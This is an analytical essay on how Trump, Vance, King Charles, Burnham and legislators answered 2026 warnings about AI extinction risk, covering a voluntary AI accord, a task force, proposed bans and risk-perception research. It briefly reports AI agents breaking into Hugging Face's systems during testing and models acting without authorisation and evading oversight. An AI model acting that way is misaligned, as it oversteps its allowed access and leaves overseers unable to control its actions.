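The accord does not name extinction among its concerns, but it addresses both routes by which AI might cause it, weapons and loss of control. Companies must watch for biological and chemical threats. They must also keep their models from breaking into computer systems "in unintended ways", as happened in the July attack on Hugging Face, a small-scale case of lost control.

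But a company could set up all four layers and still train any model it liked, because none of them specifies a test result that would require it to stop. The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the companies will develop the standards together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

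The accord may have added little for some signatories. Amodei and Altman had already promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which the accord does not guarantee its auditors. The accord may have been a bigger change for Meta and xAI, whose leaders had made no comparable commitment in reply to Amodei.

The accord is a voluntary agreement, not a law, and nobody can enforce it. Trump called it morally binding, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). A company that broke it would face no penalty but would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That risk may encourage compliance, since executives who signed the accord alongside the president would find it awkward to ignore. The signatories also conceded that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

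Zuckerberg wrote that the accord "should give people more confidence" that AI would work as intended. The value of that reassurance depends on whether the auditors find problems and the companies fix them.

Trump had already ordered a voluntary scheme in June 2026, before the September alarm. It allowed the government to examine frontier models before their release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm thinks the accord went "in the other direction", towards lighter regulation. The difference may be smaller than the firm suggests, because both were voluntary.

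Outsiders had trouble judging the June scheme because the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models. A coalition of groups asked for its release in September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They argued that Congress needed to see the framework to write its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews such important technology. The objection is fair, because a safety check can hardly reassure citizens who don't know what it consists of.

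### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Trump charged the group with keeping America in the lead and protecting Americans' interests.

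Clayton takes the danger more seriously than Trump's word "hoax" suggests. At his confirmation hearing, he had described AI as both an opportunity and a threat, and said that with such things "you better get your arms around it".

The task force first met on 15 October. It told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael's committee, one of three, would work out how companies should warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", quoted in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) Kupor's committee would deal with critical infrastructure and Ferguson's with law enforcement.

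This is less strict than it sounds. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave risk management mainly to the industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would pursue any wrongdoing, but they can act only under existing laws, and breaking the accord is not in itself an offence. He compared the work to finance, where regulators developed risk models together with the banks. The comparison makes the accord seem stronger than it is, because financial regulators can also punish a bank that takes too much risk.

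The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study the risks. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the closest the administration has come to studying loss of control over AI.

Sacks, a technology investor who co-hosts the All-In podcast, leads the official study of whether people can control AI. The audience at his summit applauded when Trump called the fear a hoax, but Sacks has been less dismissive. On 13 September he wrote to Altman and Amodei, "I don't see what you see in the lab", and said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down. The task force has 120 days, though the administration can extend this. If the count began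 with the first meeting, the 120 days would end in mid-February 2027.

### The case for not slowing down

Trump and his officials most often cite competition with China. Clayton made the argument most carefully, telling the Wall Street Journal that falling behind increases the risks from America's adversaries and that "being first will better enable us to address those risks". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned on CNN that if Congress hurried to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He thought the companies should take the lead in making AI safer.

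This argument is fairly strong for the weapons route. If AI can help somebody design a virus or shut down a power grid, a government has good reason to want better AI than its rivals, to deter them and to defend itself. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because an American system that escapes its makers is no safer than a foreign one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, an American company. Coxon made a related point on NBC, where he called for international coordination and said that without it the United States risked "running the same race with China, which could be equally dangerous".

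In December Trump said that America had "a good lead". This also partly weakens his case against slowing down, because a country with a good lead can slow down a little and stay ahead. Trump could reply that America has the lead only because nobody slowed down.

Economic growth is the second part of the case. On 4 December Trump spoke at a groundbreaking ceremony in Phoenix for the chip manufacturer TSMC. He said its Arizona projects would create 111,000 jobs, including 43,000 in construction. According to the transcript in RealClearPolitics' *Trump Warns* (2026), he also promised "unbelievable medical and scientific breakthroughs". These benefits may well be large, and delaying them would do harm if the danger were imaginary. But they outweigh the danger only if extinction is very unlikely, which is disputed and can't be settled with job figures.

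Officials also suspect the companies' motives. Vance told the conservative broadcaster Steve Deace that he worried when technology companies said, "We've lost control." His solution, in Blaze Media's *JD Vance to Steve Deace* (2026), is to hold the companies accountable without giving them "regulatory protection" or allowing "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls its own regulation, usually to the disadvantage of smaller rivals. Sacks, suspecting a different motive, told the laboratories to stop pretending that they wanted to slow down for purely altruistic reasons, since they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

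Sacks is right that a company needs nobody's permission to slow down. Altman gave that view some support that weekend when he said he would delay selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 on safety grounds. But Sacks's "go ahead" does not address Amodei's concern that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival that doesn't. Amodei wanted the government to help all the companies slow down together.

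Holding companies liable is a sensible way to deal with many harms, because a firm that expects to pay for damage will take more care to prevent it. But a threat of damages does much less than a rule that applies beforehand when the harm is extinction, which would leave nobody to sue, or a disaster bigger than a company could pay for.

The accord also fits poorly with Vance's worry about capture. Six of the largest AI companies now meet to write standards for their own industry. Start-ups can ignore these standards while they are voluntary, but if Congress made them law, as the accord suggests it might, small firms would have to follow rules written by their biggest competitors. Yet on the day of the signing, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive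 order and industry accord*.

### Vance at Samford University

On 1 December, after the Republicans had lost the midterm elections, Vance spoke to students at Samford University, a Christian university in Alabama. Only students, employees and invited guests could attend the hour-long event, according to RedState's *JD Vance Scheduled to Speak at Alabama College* (2026). The university's Black Student Union had protested against the invitation. A Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, *Vance lays out early 2028 pitch, signalling path beyond Trump* (2026), treated the speech as an early sign of how Vance might run for president in 2028.

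Vance's main fear was economic. He said AI could bring "great prosperity" but also "extraordinary inequality of wealth", and that robots would not take everyone's job but "could turn us into wage slaves in our own country". Reuters describes this as a warning about unregulated AI, but the sentence it quotes doesn't mention regulation. His view of work was gloomier than in Paris, where he had promised that AI would never replace human beings.

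Vance was reassuring about the larger danger. He said "Superintelligence, I really believe, will be just fine" as long as man is "in control of the robots, not the other way around." He cited the Book of Genesis in support, in which God gives humans dominion over the earth. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* also quotes him asking Congress for a law to protect free speech from AI censorship. The magazine found it contradictory to want both regulation and the unchecked spread of AI.

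The condition about control matters more than the promise. Researchers who fear extinction also believe superintelligence could be fine if people stay in control of it, and they are afraid because they don't know how to keep that control. Hubinger had openly said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for this. Vance stated the same goal, but the only new law he asked for was about speech.

In a speech to Air Force Academy graduates earlier in 2026, Vance had already called public concerns about AI understandable and said he worried most about how it would change warfare, according to IBTimes UK's *JD Vance Tells Air Force Grads They Can't Boo Him*.

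### Whether the administration changed its position

Three days after Vance's speech, at the ceremony in Phoenix, Trump praised the word "superintelligence" and then added, "Sometimes it might be too super." He said people had to be "a little bit careful with that", then went back to chips and tariffs. He had already told a rally on 14 October that AI could become "too super". His earlier remarks make these look like weaker evidence that he had begun to take the danger seriously.

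| Date | Speaker and setting | Words | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Trump, to reporters | "No, I don't have any" | Dismissal |
| 13 September | Trump, to reporters | "I'm not downplaying" | Partial acknowledgement |
| 14 September | Trump, call to Huang | "The whole thing is a hoax" | Dismissal |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies, accord | "robust internal controls" | Reassurance |
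| 1 December | Vance, Samford University | "will be just fine" | Reassurance |
| 4 December | Trump, TSMC ceremony | "a little bit careful" | Partial acknowledgement |

Trump had also asked for care in September, on the same call in which he used the word "hoax", so his December remark repeated what he had said from the start. His tone had softened, and he no longer wrote about traitors and conspiracies. But a speech at a factory ceremony calls for a gentler tone than an angry post, and one aside is weak evidence of a new attitude. According to iDNES.cz, as of 4 December he still didn't share the fear of losing control of AI and maintained that nobody could hold back its development.

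The administration seems to have dismissed the fear while overseeing AI, rather than changed its position with the task force and the accord. Trump had ordered the voluntary review of new models in June, well before he spoke of a hoax, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had warned of risks from Anthropic's model. Oversight became more detailed during the autumn, with committees and deadlines, but companies could still refuse it.

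The administration mostly avoided the tension between dismissing AI's dangers and overseeing the technology by treating different risks separately. Trump dismissed extinction and robot takeovers, while his officials dealt with hacking, biological threats and incident reporting, which sound like ordinary security matters. These positions are consistent, since a person can believe that AI will never cause human extinction but may hack a bank.

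The division is hardest to maintain for "model control", because officials want companies to report small failures of the kind that researchers cite as early signs of a larger one. If Sacks's study concluded that controlling advanced models is a serious unsolved problem, Trump would have to explain why his own advisers were worried about part of what he had called a hoax.

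## How other leaders and legislators answered in 2026

On 17 September 2026, three days after President Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, King Charles III told a gathering of AI executives in Scotland that AI's development was "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". Charles is a head of state like Trump, but he has no executive power and can't propose laws.

### The King's guests at Dumfries House

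The King's meeting with AI leaders was already planned when Jacob Coxon posted, so it was not a response to him. On the morning of 8 September, hours before the post, *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for* (Stan, 2026) described plans for about 30 AI leaders to attend. A royal official said at the time that the King would listen rather than give his views.

The guests at Dumfries House, the headquarters of the King's charity, included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's chief financial officer Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to The Korea Times' *The king and AI* (2026). Buckingham Palace also expected someone from Anthropic. Pope Leo's special envoy was also invited, according to Channel 4 News. In his 42,000-word encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, the Pope had called for preserving human dignity during a technological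 revolution.

The King wanted his guests to urgently consider the "existential dangers of such technologies falling into the wrong hands", and he asked, "Surely, then, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" The first remark is about the use of AI for weapons, whereas Coxon and Evan Hubinger had mainly warned about loss of control. The question could cover both. The day before, OpenAI had reported six incidents of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, including acting without authorisation and evading oversight.

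The King acknowledged the fear but offered very little reassurance. In 2023, Rishi Sunak had told people not to lose sleep, because his government was dealing with the danger. The King cannot make promises for a government, so he could only ask his audience to deal with the danger.

Huang, who spoke after him, opposes a slowdown. He said that when a product isn't safe enough, its maker should "hold it back and keep engineering", as companies had always done. Channel 4 News complained that he made AI sound like a dishwasher that needed tweaking. His rule makes sense for some dangers, since the public can't use an unreleased model to help design a virus. It works much less well for loss of control. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while OpenAI was still testing them, so holding back the product would not have prevented the attack.

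### What the King could achieve by inviting them

Channel 4 News gives three reasons to doubt that AI companies will slow down. First, they have taken huge investments on the promise of profits that haven't arrived. Second, they compete fiercely. Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit that was supposed to restrain a race Google was winning, but OpenAI then tried to win the race itself. Third, China and the United States are competing, and neither president wants to go slower. The King can't change any of this, because he has no power to compensate companies that lose money by waiting or to punish those that don't wait.

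The King can get rivals to talk to each other. James Arroyo, who directs the Ditchley Foundation, said the gathering would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power". The foundation, a charity that promotes relations between the United States and Europe, ran the confidential talks that followed, so Arroyo is not a neutral judge of their worth. Those talks produced the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence on 4 December.

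LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* lists among the principles that AI must serve human beings and the environment, that it should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) adds human accountability and "prudence at the frontier", and says the principles are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Nvidia was among the companies that agreed to them. Huang didn't need to change his mind about a slowdown, because each company still decides for itself what prudence requires. The White House accord is also voluntary, but its signatories at least have to appoint an auditor by a set date.

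Two people who welcomed the principles showed how much the principles leave open. Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said engineers now had to put them into practice by settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and making sure somebody can intervene when things go wrong. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said the builders of AI were responsible for ensuring that "safety sets the pace of progress". If OpenAI took that literally, it would have to slow down whenever its safety research fell behind.

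The King marked the announcement with a reception at Buckingham Palace, which the prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended. The King said the issue had become "even more acute" since September and that there was "little time to lose" in ensuring humanity's safety, according to Head Topics' *King Charles warns little time to lose*, an article the site compiled partly with AI.

This was a staged appearance, much like Boorstin's hotel banquet. But the September meeting led to three months of talks between competitors, which is more than many summits produce. A company would show that the principles are useful if it cited them as its reason for delaying a model it could have sold.

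### Andy Burnham, from September to November

On 9 September, less than two months after Burnham became prime minister, Hubinger wrote that AI could "kill all humans". Later that day in the House of Commons, Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the government's AI Security Institute. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and said it could also help to keep the country safer. The headline of LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* puts his answer next to Hubinger's warning, as if he had been replying to it. The answer LBC quotes neither acknowledged nor dismissed the extinction claim.

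A government spokesperson instead offered reassurance, calling the institute the best-funded in the world and noting that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If the Financial Times report is correct, that reassurance is weak, because the institute still had no legal right to test new models.

Burnham sounded much more worried on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said AI was at a "tipping point" and could become "a technology that creates significant harm", according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

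He relied on a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026), dated 29 November, which his office published on the day of the hearing. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the institute thought this had brought recursive self-improvement without human involvement much closer in recent months. It also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

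A prime minister had now publicly described the loss-of-control route, on the advice of his own government's scientists, but he was less clear about where it might lead. The official account of his remarks, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, doesn't include the word "extinction", and "significant harm" is as ambiguous as the Bletchley declaration's "catastrophic harm". Burnham also said that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

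Several things could explain why Burnham said so much more in November than in September. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He had talked to Hassabis and to Dario Amodei of Anthropic two days before the hearing. He also called it "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July. This was his impression rather than a measurement, though politicians have good reason to notice what people ask them about.

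### The Manchester Compact

Burnham promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and his government's Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. His larger plan is international. Britain leads the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. It would rest on four guardrails:

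- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

A government could write the second and third of these into law fairly easily. The first is much harder, because it would require companies to solve alignment, and a treaty can't oblige them to use a method nobody has found. A treaty could oblige them to wait until somebody finds one, but that would be close to the ban on superintelligence that Burnham's government had already declined to support.

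The timetable is also slow for a danger that Burnham called urgent. He conceded that the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit and said the institute would publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

A compact would need the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their main rivals are based, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The American counterpart of Britain's testing institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. Britain can offer other governments good evidence about the most powerful models, but it has much less say over the companies that build them.

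### Beijing and Brussels

China's government also disliked the September warnings. Asked about Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to *AI Bill* (2026), an article in the small culture magazine Stanisland Magazine. His response did not seem to fit Trump's claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

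Guo's complaint sounds like a dismissal of Amodei's fears, but he may have been objecting more to Amodei's politics. Amodei's plan left authoritarian countries until last, which a Chinese official could easily see as confrontational. Guo also presented global governance of AI as worth protecting, which suggests he doesn't consider the technology harmless.

President Xi Jinping had said at a conference in Shanghai that AI would "always remain under human control", according to the same article. The magazine reports this as his belief. It is unclear from a short, translated quotation whether he was predicting that people will stay in control, which would be reassurance, or saying that they must, which is the same principle Burnham stated.

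Constantin reported that the European Commission called for global rules in the week of Coxon's resignation, before Trump and Xi were due to meet. The call was consistent with Ursula von der Leyen's 2023 speech. But rules can hardly be global without the United States and China. When reporters asked Trump about extinction that Thursday, he said his concern was that America would be in "a very bad position" if it didn't win. He estimated that America was about a year ahead of China.

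The leaders in London, Beijing and Brussels all said they wanted some international arrangement. None of them proposed in these statements that anyone stop building more powerful models, though some legislators proposed this.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the House of Commons on 8 September that would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Coxon posted on 9 September, British time, so the bill can't have been a reaction to him. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had drafted the bill, and its supporters could point to recent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer.

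Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition doesn't compare the system with human intelligence, which avoids a long argument about what intelligence is. But an inspector would have to judge what a system could do to a government before it had done it. The definition might also cover a program with little general intelligence that was very good at shutting down police computers.

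Sobel's bill partly deals with this by letting the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to superintelligence. That power would probably matter more than the ban, because a company would not announce that it had built an illegal superintelligence, but officials might be able to count the chips it was buying.

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties. They asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". He later adopted the G20 part of their request but not the ban. The letter shows that support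 crossed party lines, but not that it was large, since the signatories made up about one in twenty members of the two houses.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills rarely pass. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says that MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue and pressure ministers, and that this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, due on 13 November.

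In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act. They wanted to ban the development of superintelligence and halt AI development more generally until the country had safety regulations, so their proposal seems to go further than Sobel's. It had little chance while Trump was president, because he could veto it and the Republican Speaker of the House opposed hurried regulation. Like Sobel, Sanders and Casar wanted other countries to adopt similar rules.

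### Calls for a treaty and a regulator

After the researchers' warnings, Darren Jones, a former Labour minister, proposed a milder response in letters to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He called for a treaty for the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". He said the debate ranged from the end of humanity to marketing hype before a share sale, and that "either way, governments must now step in".

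The right remedy depends on who is right, though that argument is attractive because it doesn't require settling the question first. A treaty may be badly needed if the warnings are true. But if a company invented them to sell shares, a financial regulator should investigate, and a treaty on superintelligence would not help the misled investors.

On 11 September, Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the letter to Burnham, asked the government what discussions it was holding with other governments about an international regulatory approach to superintelligence. Lord Wood replied on 28 September, as recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said AI brought "serious risks" and described how Britain shares information about frontier models with its partners and chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. He did not mention any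 talks about rules or use the word "superintelligence".

Wood also said that Britain regulates most AI systems "at the point of use", through existing regulators. A medical regulator, for example, can check a program that reads X-rays when a hospital wants to use it. This approach suits dangers that begin when somebody uses a product, but it does nothing about an agent that escapes from a laboratory during training, before anyone has put it to use.

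Two parliamentary committees wanted more. One of them, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called on 14 September for an AI bill and a single regulator. LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* reports that the committee's worries included privacy and people's right to challenge decisions made about them. Sobel said that, fundamentally, people should know when AI is used in decisions that affect them. People can agree with that without believing that AI will kill anyone, so such a bill may be easier to pass than a ban.

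In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the House of Commons proposed rules that address the fear of losing control much more directly. It wanted a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, stop a company from deploying a model and suspend services whose risks nobody could control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. It had heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, and that some models can't reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. The committee nevertheless called its report *Guardrails for Growth*, and argued that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years if people trusted it enough to use it.

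| Proposal | From | Main aim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Superintelligence Bill | Alex Sobel, British MP | Ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors | Introduced 8 September, without government support |
| Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, US Congress | Ban superintelligence and pause wider development until safety rules exist | Proposed |
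| Treaty on superintelligence | Darren Jones, British MP | International safety rules, without a ban on innovation | Request in a letter |
| AI Bill | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Protect rights, with a single regulator | Recommendation, 14 September |
| AI Safety and Security Bill | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Let a regulator halt dangerous training or deployment | Recommendation, November |
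| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | British government | Tougher cyber rules for essential services, and reports of serious attacks within 24 hours | Government bill, not yet passed on 1 December |

The last of these had the best prospects because the government had promised to pass it, and it had the least to do with extinction. It would help Britain withstand attacks, including those by a rogue AI, but it would not stop anyone from building such an AI.

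### The American midterm elections

Trump's party lost the US midterm elections on 3 November. AI had been a significant issue in the campaign, but the loss alone does not show that voters were punishing him for calling the danger a hoax.

The result alone can't support that conclusion. Voters who were angry about AI may have been thinking of jobs or electricity bills, and many others will have voted on the cost of living or on Trump himself. Even a survey showing that people who feared extinction mostly voted Democratic would prove little, because Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans and would have voted for their party anyway.

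A better test would follow the same people through the year. Researchers would record how each person voted in 2024 and ask separately about extinction, jobs and data centres before the 2026 election. They could then compare people who had voted the same way and gave the same answers on jobs and data centres, but differed on whether they feared extinction. If those who feared it had left the Republicans more often, the fear might have lost Trump's party votes.

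## What public answers by leaders do to fear and trust

President Trump's claim in September 2026 that the fear of AI was a "hoax" may have relieved some supporters and made some opponents more alarmed. People who had missed the warnings may have heard of them from others making fun of his reply. If AI later does serious damage, people who believed him will have a reason to trust him less. Because these effects can happen together, people may have moved in opposite directions even if a national average stays flat.

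Researchers also have to measure fear and trust separately, because a person can trust the president and still fear AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, found that trust and perceived risk both helped predict who wanted to slow AI development.

### Why some dangers are hard to talk down

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent years asking people to rate hazards such as pesticides, handguns and X-rays. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that two qualities mattered most. One was dread, which is high when people feel they can't control a danger and think it could kill many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high when a danger is new, invisible or slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

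Experts' ratings of risk followed the expected number of deaths much more closely than laypeople's did. When Slovic and his colleagues had people rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, college students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th.

Extinction by AI would presumably score near the top on both dread and unfamiliarity. A leader who says only that it is very unlikely addresses the experts' question of how probable it is but does little about the dread. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public opinion in several countries, also compares AI with nuclear energy, where people's views on regulation react strongly to perceived risk and to prominent events.

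People who can't judge a danger themselves can ask whether they trust whoever is in charge of it. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that people who trusted the authorities responsible for a hazard thought it less risky, but only when they knew little about the hazard. This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since people who are relaxed about a technology may find its managers easy to trust.

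If trust works like this, Trump had his best chance with people who trusted him and knew little about AI. But not many people trusted him to start with. Amherst Indy's *New UMass Amherst Poll Finds Trump’s Approval Down to 32%* (2026) reported that in late August, 32 per cent of Americans approved of his performance as president and 64 per cent disapproved.

The accord he signed with six AI companies has a similar problem, because it reassures only those who trust the companies to police themselves. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

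### What partisans learn from their leaders

Trust in a politician depends heavily on party. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argues that most people have no settled view on most issues. In his account, they pick up arguments from politicians and the news, reject those they recognise as coming from the other side, and answer pollsters with whatever is on their mind at the time. Political scientists call a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure an *elite cue*.

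A cue can only influence people who hear it and know which side it comes from, so it should most affect those who follow politics closely. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. While most American politicians supported the war, attentive liberals and conservatives tended to support it too. After politicians split, attentive liberals turned against the war, but attentive conservatives mostly didn't.

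*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) applies the same argument to AI, and warns that on polarised issues people tend to follow their own party's leaders and rely less on the substance of the argument. But for years AI had few party cues to follow. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022 and studied new laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They argue that early AI bills attracted votes from both parties partly because AI did not yet belong to either. Cooperation became harder once politicians tied AI to subjects on which the parties had already taken sides. (Only about 2 per cent of the legislators they wrote to took part.)

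Trump tied AI to climate change on 14 September, when he wrote on Truth Social that the claim about AI taking over the world was a hoax "just like Global 'Warming'", and blamed the "Radical Left". That gave Republicans who had long thought climate change exaggerated, but had never thought about superintelligence, a reason to view the two the same way.

But Republicans were also hearing other cues. Steve Bannon, a hard-right Trump ally, had called for federal action on AI, CNA reported, and Senator Ted Cruz had voiced alarm the week Jacob Coxon resigned. Conservatives could therefore remain worried about AI without siding with the Democrats.

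Cues also seem to be weaker in ordinary news than in most laboratory studies. The political scientist Rasmus Skytte tested 70 real news articles about political proposals on 12,177 Americans, with and without the party cues. According to *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of his 2025 paper, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion, whereas earlier experiments with simple, artificial cues had often found large ones. Trump's remark may have been stronger than the average cue in those articles, because "hoax" is easy to understand and many headlines repeated it.

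A cue can also repel supporters of the other party. In two experiments by Ma and Miles (2025), people supported an imaginary free trade agreement less when they read that their own party opposed it or that the opposing party supported it. If the same happens with AI, Trump's enthusiasm may have made some Democrats more hostile to the technology and more willing to believe the worst about it. That would fit YouGov's finding that concern rose among liberals but not among conservatives, though liberals could have become more worried for other reasons, some of which predate Trump's return to office.

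### How a reply can carry the warning further

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues proposed a theory they called the social amplification of risk. They argued that society's reaction to a danger depends both on the danger itself and on the people who pass on news of it. Reporters, campaigners, officials and friends can each make the danger seem larger or smaller. A president who says there is nothing to fear is trying to make it seem smaller, but his reply is also news, so it gives editors a reason to explain the fear again.

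People who mock a leader's reply to fears about AI also have to explain what it was about. *Donald Trump said that the only control needed over AI* (2026), on the British humour site The Poke, collected 23 jokes about Trump's claim that AI's only necessary guardrail was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. One of the jokers called his post "the scariest thing he could have possibly said". The article opened by saying that people in the industry thought AI could kill all humans within ten years, and it included the BBC's clip of a warning from Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

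The site had published a similar article a few days earlier, *Donald Trump was asked how he’d stop AI destroying humanity* (2026). Among the jokes, it included a serious post by Bernie Sanders demanding a pause in AI development.

Mockery can't have caused the original surge, because Coxon's post had spread widely before Trump wrote about guardrails. The Poke also assumed that its readers had heard the news. The jokes may have kept the danger on people's minds for longer, but it isn't known how many people saw them or learned of the extinction claim from them. X could find out by counting the accounts that saw a joke about Trump's reply but no earlier post about extinction.

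Psychologists once worried about a related effect, that denying a claim makes people believe it more because they hear it again. Later experiments have mostly failed to find this effect, so Trump's denial that robots would take over probably did not convince many people that they would.

### When events contradict the speaker

In its crisis communication manual, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advises officials not to over-reassure people. Peter Sandman, a consultant whose work influenced such guidance, recommends admitting uncertainty and erring slightly on the alarming side. He argues that the public more easily forgives an official who says "it's less bad than we feared" than one who has to say it's worse.

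Slovic found some evidence in 1993 that trust is easier to lose than to gain. He had students rate how much imaginary news about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers. They said bad news, such as an accident, would lower their trust much more than good news, such as a year of safe operation, would raise it.

In May 1990 many people in Britain were asking whether they could catch BSE, or mad cow disease, from eating beef. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter Cordelia in front of cameras at a boat show in Suffolk. She wouldn't eat it, so he took a bite himself. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to humans, and the human form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

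The public inquiry into BSE, led by Lord Phillips, concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers had believed the risk to humans was remote. But they had been so anxious to prevent an alarmist overreaction that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. Although ministers had been sincere, people felt betrayed when the government admitted the link to human disease in 1996, and they lost confidence in what it said about other risks.

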